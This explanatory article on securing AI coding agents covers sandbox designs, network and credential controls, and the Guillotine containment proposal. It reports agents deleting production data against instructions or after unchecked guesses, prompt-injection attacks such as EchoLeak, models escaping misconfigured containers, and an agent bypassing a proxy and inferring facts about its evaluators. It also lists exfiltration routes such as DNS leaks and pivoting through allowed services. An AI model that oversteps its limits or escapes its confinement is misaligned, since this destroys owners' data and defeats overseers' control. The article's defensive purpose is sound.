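# Sandboxes, multi-agent security and posture management for AI agents

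## What an AI agent does and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results to it. An agent can run commands, change files, call online services, send email and pass work to other agents, depending on what its owner connects it to. A mistake that would make a chatbot write a bad paragraph may make an agent delete a database.

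Security engineers have three broad ways to limit such damage. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials the code inside it can reach. A divided architecture splits a system into components, or into several agents, so that none holds all the information and all the authority. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) continuously discovers and assesses an organisation's AI systems, their settings and their access.

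One example recurs throughout. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the login module of a company's web application. The agent runs on the developer's own machine, where it can access the repository (the folder of source code and its recorded history), a package registry (a public store from which programs download ready-made libraries), and a cloud credential (a token that lets its holder change the servers and databases behind the application). Fixing the bug requires the repository, and may require the registry if the fix calls for a newer library. It doesn't require the credential, which is in a settings file left over from earlier work.

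### One turn of the loop

Given a request like this, OpenAI's coding agent Codex might read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, test again, correct a style error and test once more before recording the change, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. Each step is a tool call, in which the model makes a structured request for one action but does not perform it itself.

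Bolin (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, explains the mechanism in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness, the program around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to use the command line to print the file that holds the login code. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

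Codex resends the conversation each time it calls the model, so whatever the agent has read stays in the model's input. A line from a file the agent opened at step 3 is still there at step 30, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

In this loop, a tool call is only text until the harness acts on it, which gives defenders a chance to intervene. Before the call is executed, a program other than the model can compare it with a policy, refuse it, ask a person to approve it, or run it where it can do little harm. This makes the step before execution a natural place for a boundary, a point where a sandbox or policy refuses access and something outside the model enforces the refusal. *The Agent Loop*, a walkthrough of how coding agents work, lists the steps Codex follows for every tool call: check approval, apply the sandbox policy, execute inside the sandbox, and collect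 the result. Codex also puts a description of the sandbox in the prompt, including the folders the agent may write to and the rules for asking permission. This description may save the model some futile attempts, but it does not enforce the limits.

A sandbox restricts only the tools that run inside it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own command-line tool. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs, have to supply their own guardrails.

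A command that looks harmless can also run harmful code. An agent might ask to run a project's tests, for example, but the tests are programs that the agent may have just rewritten, and they can start other programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as its main argument for operating-system limits. A check inside the application can inspect a tool call and its arguments, but not what happens once control passes to another process. Operating-system limits cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

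### Three sources of harm

The simplest case is a plain error. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) retells a developer's account, first posted on Reddit, of eleven repair jobs given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the developer's files, which was meant to keep changes away from the originals. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live files. When the agent emptied the copy, it followed the junctions, and within 103 seconds it had deleted 48,218 live files along with the roughly 7,300 it was supposed to remove. Nobody had attacked the agent, and clearing out the test copy was part of its job, but it was wrong about where the folders led.

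Errors of this kind can also happen on an ordinary file system. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to a message that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes.

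An attacker can also take over an agent by putting text in material it reads. This is prompt injection, and it works when the agent follows the text as if it were an instruction from its user. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this form indirect, and calls it direct when the attacker is the person typing to the system. The paper's real-world example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot from mid-2025. An email containing a crafted prompt could cause Copilot to send out sensitive data without the recipient doing anything.

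The weakness comes from the loop, which gives the model the user's request and the contents of a stranger's file as text in one prompt. Codex assigns roles to the instructions and messages in the prompt, ranking system text above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. But a role only indicates how much weight the model should give the text, and nothing outside the model enforces the ranking. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) compare this to an old root cause of software vulnerabilities, storing program code and data in the same memory. They observe that language models blur the distinction between code and data further because text drives the models' reasoning.

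Hostile text could reach the agent fixing the login bug by many routes. NVIDIA lists malicious repositories, pull requests (changes that outsiders propose to the code), a project's recorded history, the instruction files that coding agents read when they start work, and replies from MCP tools. The registry is another route. In an attack on Nx, a widely used build tool, malicious code directed AI agents already installed on developers' machines to search for access tokens and keys and send them out, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese round-up of agent incidents.

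Some agents exceed their instructions in order to finish the task, and @IT gives two second-hand accounts of this. In the first, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, told an agent on the coding platform Replit eleven times to change nothing during a freeze. The agent decided that recreating the database tables was the cleanest fix and destroyed more than 1,200 records. The second is closer to the running example. An Amazon engineer used the company's coding agent, Kiro, on a minor bug in a cost-reporting service. Kiro, which had an operator's permissions, decided it was best to delete the production environment and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions.

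An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, shows how the categories can overlap. In April 2026 the firm's agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. When it hit a credential mismatch, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider, that held the production database. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes the agent's later explanation to the founder, Jer Crane, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own motives is also generated text, so it deserves limited weight. If the explanation is accurate, the agent both overreached, since nobody had asked for a deletion, and was mistaken about what the volume contained.

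It is hard to say how common such damage is. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases with no attacker involved, but it doesn't count the agents in use, so the failure rate is unknown. Cyera also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

The best way to prevent a harmful action depends partly on its cause. Better models may make fewer mistakes, and filters may catch some hostile text. But a boundary outside the model blocks a forbidden deletion whatever led the model to propose it.

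### Principles from older computer security

Much of the vocabulary for such boundaries comes from 1970s papers about multi-user computers. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out eight design principles, two of which matter most here.

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The 1975 argument for it considers accidents and errors first and deliberate misuse second, which suits agents well. But NVIDIA points out that coding agents commonly run their tools with all the permissions of the user who started them. In the running example, following least privilege would mean removing the cloud credential before the agent starts.

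Access to the registry is harder to decide, because nobody knows at the outset whether the fix will need a new library. Zhang and colleagues see this as a general obstacle, since an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts and a fixed, hand-written list of permissions soon becomes inadequate. They add that people tend to avoid or turn off security measures that burden them too much, so a very strict policy can fail to protect anything.

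Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Zhang and colleagues stress that this applies to each attempt, not just the first. Likewise, NVIDIA advises that when a person permits an action that breaks the sandbox's normal limits, the permission should cover only that instance, because allowing once and running many times "is not an adequate control". A tool outside the sandbox or a subprocess invisible to the harness violates complete mediation, even if every visible tool call is carefully checked.

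Both principles concern what a program may access. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked what happens to information after a program has legitimately received it. He considered a customer who gives data to a service written by somebody else. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Bad work shows up as wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can send information only to its caller.

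Lampson listed several ways a service could leak a customer's data. It could write the data to a file that the service's owner can read, or send a message. It could also encode a few bits in the bill it issues, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program can observe. He sorted these into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Complete isolation would close all of them, but he judged it impractical because a useful program has to call others. He proposed a workable, transitive rule instead: if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too.

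Lampson's analysis applies closely to agents. An attacker who plants text in a bug report plays the role of the service's owner, and the login agent has legitimate channels that carry information outward, including its requests to the registry and the code change it publishes. Blocking these channels entirely would stop the work. Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between calls, a condition that any agent with lasting memory breaks. A sandbox also can't detect that the login fix is wrong. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, and NVIDIA likewise leaves users to judge whether a coding tool's output is accurate.

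Every such scheme depends on some parts working correctly. Engineers call these parts the trusted computing base, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, responsible for enforcing a security policy. For the login agent, it would include the operating system, the sandbox and the part of the harness that applies the rules. It should not include the model, but it does when the only protection is a sentence in the prompt, as with Lemkin's eleven requests, because enforcement then depends on the model.

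Blast radius is a newer term for everything an attacker or a malfunction could damage after taking full control of one component. It does not account for how likely the failure is. Crane's complaints about Railway were largely about blast radius: access tokens worked across all environments, and the backups sat on the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, reproduces the request, which carried an access token, so to the provider the deletion was authorised. The developer who lost 48,218 files had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the agent also damaged the store of past versions on the same machine. Baude's notes survived because Dropbox held copies elsewhere.

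A provider can limit the damage an agent does without changing the agent. Tom's Hardware first reported that PocketOS appeared unable to recover anything beyond a three-month-old backup. Its follow-up, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, reports that the provider, Railway, recovered the data and now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as its website dashboard already did.

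### What each family of defence acts on

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach while it runs. For the login agent, it might allow writes only inside the repository and network traffic only to the registry, and keep the credential outside the sandbox. These limits would have stopped an error like the one with the junctions, provided the sandbox checked where a link leads and not just the folder's name. A sandbox cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted changes inside the permitted area, so the agent could still wreck the repository. File limits alone would not have prevented the damage at PocketOS, which was caused by a valid request sent over the network.

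A divided architecture limits what each component knows and may do, and its designers set most of those limits before the task begins. Zhang and colleagues sketch one, somewhat confusingly named AgentSandbox. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, the system creates a short-lived agent, passes it only the data the task requires, screens its traffic and its answer, and then discards it. An injected instruction may still take control of the short-lived agent, but that agent holds little data worth stealing, and the instruction is lost when the agent is discarded. This also restores something like Lampson's condition that a confined program have no memory. In the login bug example, one component could read the public bug report and another could edit the code, while a separate program held the cloud credential and released changes only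 after review. The drawback is that components must exchange data to work together, and any data they exchange can carry hostile text.

Posture management deals with how systems and permissions are set up before an agent acts or between its actions. An assessment of a developer's machine could find that a coding agent can read a settings file, that the file contains a cloud token, and that the token gives access to production. Posture management doesn't block actions as they happen, so its value depends on somebody removing the token in time. At PocketOS, the overly broad token and the backups stored beside the data were both in place before the agent began its work, which took nine seconds.

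## Isolating the computer an agent works on

Suppose the agent fixing the login bug runs the project's tests, and a test program tries to open the settings file that holds the cloud credential. To read the disk, the program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the disk, memory and network. Sandbox designs differ mainly in which kernel receives that request, and therefore in how much would have to go wrong before the program got the file.

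### Restricting an ordinary process

The lightest designs send the agent's requests to the computer's own kernel and configure it to refuse more of them. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt checks a program's requests against a profile of permitted operations. Linux has several partial equivalents, which tools often combine. Landlock lets a process give up access to all but a list of folders. Seccomp filters system calls by type and by simple arguments, so it can block a whole category of request but can't filter by file name. Bubblewrap is a small program that starts another program inside namespaces, kernel features that give a process its own view of the file system and other resources.

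Under Seatbelt or Landlock, the kernel denies the test program permission to open the settings file. Under bubblewrap, the kernel may report that the file does not exist, because whoever set up the sandbox left it out of the program's view.

The program still shares the host's kernel, processor and memory. The developers of gVisor, a rival design, describe a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". One exploitable bug in any part of the kernel that the program can still reach, or a mistake in the profile, is enough to compromise the host.

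A stricter system-call filter exposes less of the kernel but breaks more software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites counts showing that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needs 224. A coding agent is closer to the Ubuntu installation, since it runs compilers, package installers and whatever programs the tests start.

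### Containers

A container combines namespaces, a seccomp filter and control groups (cgroups), which cap the processor time and memory that a set of processes can use. It also has its own file tree. When the test program tries to open the settings file, the host kernel searches only that tree, so it won't find the file unless someone has mounted its folder in the container. The container still shares the host kernel, so one kernel bug can defeat it too.

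Containers also have many settings, a few of which can undo the isolation. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that capable models reliably broke out of misconfigured containers in SandboxEscapeBench, a test from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to a later note, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has saturated the public set. The testers planted the weaknesses, told the models to get out and did little monitoring, so the results don't show how likely a model is to break out of a well-maintained system. Strictly, a program that leaves a misconfigured container hasn't escaped a boundary, because the boundary wasn't being enforced.

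These misconfigurations are common, though, and Marchand and colleagues observe that much open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers. They cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the bare minimum and to put the container inside it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed a similar rule in the first version of Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. It used containers to separate each customer's programs from one another, but never ran different customers' programs on the same virtual machine.

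### A kernel that runs as a program

gVisor, which came out of Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's. This second kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and reimplements the Linux system-call interface from scratch in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits.

When the test program tries to open the settings file, gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry can't normally open host files either, so it sends the request to a companion process called the Gofer, which has slightly more privilege. If the operator has mapped the file's folder into the sandbox, the Gofer opens the file and gives the Sentry a handle to read it. Otherwise the request fails. gVisor's *Security Model* also describes an option called directfs that lets the Sentry open files itself.

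The Sentry can answer many other requests alone. For example, it looks up a program's process number in its own private table. When a program requests the kernel's log, the Sentry returns invented entries such as "Committing treasure map to memory", so an operator can quickly check that gVisor is running by reading the log.

The sandbox still shares the host kernel, but reaches it only through the limited calls that the Sentry is allowed to make. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. gVisor's developers acknowledge that a flaw in the software that manages containers could start a container without gVisor. They also acknowledge that gVisor does not prevent side channels, in which one program infers another's data from effects such as timing, because sandboxed programs run directly on the shared processor. Side channels are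 closely related to the covert channels that Lampson described.

The extra kernel slows some work down but barely affects pure calculation. In figures gVisor (2021) published from Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, intercepting a system call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary call. gVisor's *Production guide* warns of slower performance for programs that use files or the network heavily, and installing libraries and running tests can involve a lot of both.

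Software also fails if it needs a kernel feature that nobody has reimplemented. A gVisor post about software-engineering tasks describes tracing such failures across tens of thousands of cases. Possible causes include missing system files, small differences from Linux, and timing bugs that slower system calls make more likely. These failures could be a particular problem for a coding agent, which might mistake them for bugs in the code it is repairing.

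### MicroVMs

A virtual machine also has a second kernel, called the guest kernel, but the processor helps keep it apart from the host. Software called a hypervisor creates and supervises virtual machines. Ordinary virtual machines typically take seconds to start. A microVM is a small virtual machine built to start quickly, and AWS developed Firecracker to run microVMs for Lambda.

In a microVM, the test program's request goes to the guest kernel, which looks for the settings file on a virtual disk. If the guest kernel needs data that isn't in its memory, it requests numbered blocks from the virtual disk, and Firecracker has the host read them from a disk image. The host kernel never handles a request for the settings file by name. The program can't get the file unless somebody copied it into the image. Agache and colleagues chose this arrangement over sharing a host folder because file-system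 code is large and complex, and sharing a folder would have let the guest reach more of the host's.

The microVM shares the processor, the memory chips and the host kernel, including KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. AWS assumes that the guest kernel is hostile, so an attacker who takes it over should gain nothing outside the microVM without also exploiting a flaw in Firecracker or KVM. Firecracker runs inside its own sandbox, the jailer, which allows it 24 system calls and 30 device-control operations. An attacker who exploited a flaw in Firecracker would therefore still be confined. A flaw in KVM could be worse, because KVM is part of the host kernel.

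gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but they also argue that virtualization hardware doesn't make a system safe by itself. The code that imitates disks and network cards can be more complicated than a system call, and the supporting program on the host often runs unconfined. Firecracker goes a long way to meet this objection. It imitates only a handful of devices, it confines the supporting program, and it had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, against more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaced. Kata Containers, which puts each container in a virtual machine while keeping the usual container tools, was based on QEMU at the time. The label "microVM" therefore says little about how much code an operator is trusting.

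Agache and colleagues advertise that each Firecracker microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MB of extra memory, though their closing assessment gives a start time of "as little as 150ms" in production. Both start times depend on a stripped-down kernel, and the standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel added 900 milliseconds in their tests. Firecracker handled about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, a limit they expected to remove. AWS lists hardware that Firecracker doesn't support, including graphics and accelerators, so Firecracker would not suit an agent that has to train a model on a graphics processor.

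### A separate machine

When an agent runs on a physically separate machine, its requests go to that machine's kernel and disk instead of the developer's. Cloud companies rent out whole servers, known as bare metal, to customers who won't share hardware. The agent's machine and the developer's computer may still share a network, storage or user accounts, and damage can spread from one to the other through any of these.

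An air gap removes the network connection, so something harmful can cross only if a person or a removable device carries it, for example when a developer copies out the finished login fix and runs it unread. Air gaps suit agents poorly because the harness calls the model on every turn, which requires a connection unless the model also runs on the isolated side. An agent behind an air gap also can't download a new library from the registry.

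| Design | Still shared with the host | Start-up time | Cost in compatibility and speed | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Seatbelt, Landlock, seccomp, bubblewrap) | The whole kernel, apart from blocked requests | About that of an ordinary program, as no new kernel boots | Strict filters break software; a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needs 224 system calls | Coding agents on a developer's own machine |
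| Container | The kernel, behind a separate view of files and processes | Milliseconds, according to Agache and colleagues | Low with ordinary settings; stricter filters break software | Open-source agent tools, test environments |
| gVisor | The host kernel, through the Sentry's limited calls; the processor | No full Linux kernel to boot | Missing kernel features; about 800 ns to intercept a system call, against 70 ns for an ordinary one | Hosted services that run untrusted code |
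| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata) | KVM, the supporting program and the processor | Under 125 ms for Firecracker with a minimal kernel; seconds for typical virtual machines | No graphics or accelerators in Firecracker; slower disk access | Cloud services with many customers per server, such as Lambda |
| Separate machine | Only what people connect or carry between machines | A full boot, plus wiping the disk between tasks | None for software; an air gap rules out online services | Work too risky for shared hardware |

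For the login bug, process restrictions may be enough if the developer trusts the repository, but a company that runs agents on strangers' code has good reason to add a second kernel. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's blog post, takes a similar view, saying that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents but that tests of hacking ability need several layers of defence. *Agent Sandbox*, an add-on to Kubernetes, the widely used system for running containers across many machines, has one programming interface that works with either gVisor or Kata, so an operator can put off choosing between them.

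### Tools inside, or the whole harness

An operator also has to decide how much of the agent to put in the sandbox. Inspect, UK AISI's framework for testing models, puts only the tools there. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when a model asks to run a script, Inspect sends the command in from outside and collects the output. Code in the sandbox therefore can't directly edit the harness's rules or erase its logs. But Inspect still has to process the output, and UK AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day use that output to attack Inspect's own code.

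For coding tools, NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts, preferably under a separate user account. Coding tools launch many programs besides the ones the model asks for, such as hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and the start-up scripts of MCP servers. If the sandbox covers only tool calls, these programs often run outside it with the developer's full permissions.

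Putting everything inside the sandbox closes that gap, but it also puts the approval rules and logs in the same place as the code they are supposed to control. A program that takes over the harness may be able to change them, so only the sandbox's outer limits still count as a boundary.

An operator can combine the two placements by running the harness in an outer sandbox and its tools in an inner one. For the login bug, the outer sandbox could let the harness reach the model provider, while the inner one could run the tests with access only to the repository. This takes more work to set up, and each opening between the two layers is another setting that could be misconfigured.

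### Limits on writing, resources and lifetime

A sandboxed agent can cause harm outside the sandbox by leaving a file where another program will use it. Some files run automatically whenever a developer opens a command line, and others specify which programs the coding tool starts. If the agent can change one of these files, its code may later run without a sandbox. NVIDIA therefore treats limits on writing as mandatory and limits on reading outside the project folder as recommended. However, only the limit on reading would help with the leftover credential.

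NVIDIA's scheme lets the agent read and write freely in the project folder, except for configuration files. Only the user may change those, by hand, and no approval prompt can override this rule. The rule applies even inside the project because a harmful hook saved in a shared repository reaches everyone who copies it. The scheme also includes a company-wide list of sensitive locations that no individual user can unlock. Specific operations that the work requires go on an allowlist, and anything else needs case-by-case approval.

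Resource limits deal with cruder problems, such as a test that never ends or a program that fills the disk. Containers use cgroups for this, and gVisor relies on the host's cgroups too. Firecracker adds its own caps on disk and network operations per second and on the volume of data, but allows short bursts. The host enforces these caps because Agache and colleagues "do not trust the guest to implement its own limits".

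For servers that run different customers' code, Agache and colleagues recommend not merging identical pages of memory and turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs use one processor core at once. These measures make side channels harder to exploit but reduce performance somewhat, and no single layer of defense stops every side channel.

The last control is to discard the sandbox after each task and start the next task in a new one. This removes altered tools, leftover secrets and planted instructions, unless they have been saved elsewhere. Lambda is less strict. It reuses a microVM for successive calls to the same customer function, so data can persist from one call to the next. It replaces the microVM after 12 hours at most.

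Fast start-up makes it easier to dispose of sandboxes and replace them. Operators often keep a few sandboxes ready, and the average number they need is the rate at which they use new ones multiplied by the time each takes to create. If a microVM takes 125 milliseconds to create, an operator who uses eight a second needs an average of one spare. If creation took two seconds, the operator would need sixteen. Disposing of a sandbox doesn't undo anything that has already left it, such as a bad login fix that somebody has merged.

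### Nested sandboxes for dangerous tests

Some tests measure whether a model can break through a boundary, so the testers need a second boundary behind the first. In SandboxEscapeBench, each model works in a container inside a virtual machine. The testers put a file containing a secret string in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that submits the string has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known weaknesses. The harness stays outside both layers.

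During development, Marchand and colleagues found four unforeseen ways that models reached the secret without using the planted weakness. Two relied on default login details that the team had left in the virtual machine. The team closed these routes and now reads the records of successful runs to look for new ones. Experts made these mistakes while building a test of containment, so other people's container settings are probably worth checking too. The outer layer is there to limit the damage when a mistake goes unnoticed.

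The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, which UK AISI released in August 2025, makes stronger isolation easier to adopt. Its three plug-ins support Docker containers, larger groups of containers under Kubernetes, and, for high-risk tests, virtual machines under Proxmox. Its guide rates isolation separately for tools (what the model can ask for), host (how well the sandbox protects the machine beneath it) and network (what the sandbox can contact). A strong virtual machine with an open internet connection, for example, has good host isolation but weak network isolation. UK AISI has helped its American government counterpart and the AI testing organisations METR and Apollo Research to adopt the sandboxes.

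### Guillotine

All of these designs confine the code that a model asks to run. The model itself usually runs on its provider's servers. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor to confine the model too, on the assumption that a future model might study its surroundings and try to escape.

Guillotine would divide a computer into model cores, which run the model, and hypervisor cores, which supervise them. Each group would have its own memory, and no wiring would lead from the model cores to the hypervisor cores' memory. This would remove much of the shared hardware that side channels depend on. The hypervisor cores could pause the model, inspect or change its memory, cut its power, and stop it from adding new executable code.

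A request for a file would take a longer route than in any of the designs above. The model writes the request to a small area of memory that it shares with a hypervisor core, then signals that core. The core checks the request, reads the disk itself if the request is allowed, and puts the result in the shared memory. The same procedure applies to every outside device, so the hypervisor can record everything that goes in or out.

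There are six levels of isolation. The first lets the model work normally under supervision, and at the second the hypervisor restricts or logs more of its traffic. The third cuts off all the model's inputs and outputs but leaves it running for study. The fourth shuts off the power and disconnects the cables, the fifth damages the cables so that somebody has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the equipment, for instance by fire or flooding. Seven administrators share control. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five, which makes it harder for a model to get out by persuading one or two of them. If the hypervisor and the control console lose contact, the system automatically goes to the fourth level.

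Mickens and colleagues also want laws requiring the most dangerous models to run on such hardware, with inspections to check that they do. Companies that complied would face less legal liability if something still went wrong.

Guillotine adds separate hardware for the supervisor, physical shut-off and a legal duty to use both. Its weakest part is the decision about when to act. The whole system relies on a misbehaviour detector to raise the alarm, but the paper only sketches possible detectors. The paper also doesn't estimate how much delay Guillotine would add. Large models do most of their work on graphics processors, which Guillotine treats as outside devices, so the hypervisor would have to handle every exchange with them.

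Nobody appears to have built this design. The paper describes no prototype and reports no measurements, and the design would need new processors. BKC, the Harvard research centre that Mickens directs, presents it as a proposal. BKC also calls the design air-gapped, but that description fits only the stricter levels. At the lowest level, the model can still use a network through the hypervisor.

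## Controlling network access, credentials and output files

The login agent could do harm even inside a microVM that no program could break out of. It could send the company's source code to a stranger, use a credential to delete a database, or leave a file in the repository that runs hostile code on the developer's machine the next day. This is possible because useful work requires network requests, credentials and files to cross the microVM's boundary. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, georgebuilds' scheme for comparing sandboxes, describes the most common arrangement as a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials, and calls it "a false sense of security".

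### Network access

Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Under default-deny egress, the sandbox blocks every outgoing connection except those to destinations on an allowlist. NVIDIA requires this control because an attacker who hijacks an agent could otherwise open a remote connection to the machine and explore it by hand, or send out source code and secrets, which developers' machines tend to hold a lot of.

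Operators usually enforce the allowlist with a proxy, a program that receives each outgoing request and forwards it if the rules allow. In a blog post about building such a proxy, simedw (2026) starts with the easiest method, giving programs the proxy's address in environment variables, the named settings that a program passes on to programs it starts. But code in the sandbox can change or ignore those variables, or open a connection directly. The proxy therefore works only if the network layer blocks every other route out of the sandbox.

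*Permission Denied* (2026), a test of how coding agents perform under strict security settings, describes a complete setup for restricting network access. A firewall rule covers the agent's user account, including any processes the agent starts, and rejects traffic that doesn't go through a proxy. The proxy allows connections to 205 domains that developers commonly use and refuses all others. Before each run, automatic probes check that forbidden connections and several kinds of bypass fail, and that permitted connections still work. These checks would detect a firewall rule that never loaded, for example. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the sandbox and start a new one.

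A list of allowed domains gives only coarse control. If it includes a public code-hosting site, the login agent can download the company's repository from there, but it can also upload the code to an attacker's account on the same site. A path allowlist is narrower because it permits only certain addresses within a site, and often only certain kinds of request, such as reading but not uploading.

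The proxy has to decrypt traffic to check paths. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox whose proxy checks only the hostname that a program announces when it opens an encrypted connection. The paper acknowledges that this check is shallower, but the proxy never decrypts the contents. A decrypting proxy can read every message that passes through it, including any passwords, so an attacker would gain more by taking it over.

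Domain allowlists also have known technical weaknesses, several of which *Tracekit Box* (2026) lists. A program can leak data by hiding it in the names it looks up through DNS, the internet's address book. An allowed name can point to a machine inside the company's own network, or its address can change between the check and the connection. The hostname visible to the proxy can also differ from the one inside the encrypted request, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't detect the mismatch. NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS lookups to trusted servers. Its sandbox software, OpenShell, also blocks the range of addresses where cloud machines commonly fetch information about themselves, which can include credentials.

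Allowed connections can also bring in hostile material. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security firm Lasso used a poisoned software library to attack the network controls of NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed setup for the open-source agent OpenClaw.

Even a very short allowlist can reveal more than its owner expects. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how OpenClaw, initially limited to internal proxies for language models, worked out the institute's name, an employee's full name and a timeline of the institute's research. It worked out the timeline from a list of over a thousand model names, which a single permitted request returned. According to Pignati's *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping* (2026), the institute responded by forcing all outside traffic through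 the proxy, which the agent had been bypassing. It then allowed only the paths that generate content, so the agent could no longer retrieve the list of models.

Some of these clues come from the sandbox software itself. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) ran 28 checks for leaked host information on each of five products and found leaks in three. gVisor, for example, revealed the host's total memory and the product name of its hardware.

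### What the allowed services can reach

An allowlist names the services that an agent may contact, but each service has its own connections. GitLab, which sells software for storing and building code, argues in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) that an agent that takes over an allowed service can reach whatever that service can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox that had no internet access by going through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and had allowed them to use.

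An agent's effective reach is therefore the set of allowlisted services plus whatever those services can contact if the agent takes them over. If A is the set of allowed services and N(s) is everything that service s can contact, then the effective reach E is

E = A ∪ N(s₁) ∪ N(s₂) ∪ … for every service s in A.

Suppose the login agent's allowlist has three entries: the company's code server, its bug tracker and a package proxy, which fetches libraries from public registries and keeps copies. The code server can contact the build server, which turns code into a finished application. The bug tracker can contact the mail server, and the package proxy can contact any address on the internet. The agent's effective reach therefore also includes the build server, the mail server and the whole internet.

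If the company restricts the package proxy to one public registry, the agent's effective reach drops to six named systems: the three allowed services, the build server, the mail server and the registry. The agent can still install the same libraries if the registry has them.

This calculation goes only one step beyond the allowlist. If the agent could also take over the build server, it would gain that server's connections, which may include the live application. Removing the leftover cloud credential from the developer's machine would not help, because the build server has its own credentials. Effective reach is a worst case and does not measure how hard each takeover would be, but it shows which entry on the list deserves attention first.

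To make a package proxy less dangerous, GitLab suggests blocking the administrative functions that ordinary downloads never use and limiting the proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. Traffic to the proxy normally varies little, so long connections, large outward transfers and runs of requests for missing packages are worth an alert. GitLab also advises companies to protect any internal service that an untrusted agent can reach as thoroughly as one exposed to the public internet. This is demanding because companies often defend internal services less well, assuming that only colleagues can reach them.

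### Credentials

Even without the leftover cloud credential, the login agent needs a credential to publish its fix on the code server. The damage a hijacked agent could do depends on how the developer supplies that credential.

The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to put a long-lived key in an environment variable. Every program the agent starts can then inherit the key, including the project's tests and the installers that come with libraries. Credentials can also leak without an attacker. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* gives the example of an agent that is asked to set up GitHub access and reads a file of saved passwords "to save you a step". *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes attackers persuading an agent to print its settings, supposedly for debugging, and advises operators to treat logs and model outputs as possible leaks.

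A hijacked login agent could copy this key and send it out through any connection that accepts data. The attacker could then use the key from another computer to do anything it permits until somebody revoked it, even if the sandbox had been destroyed.

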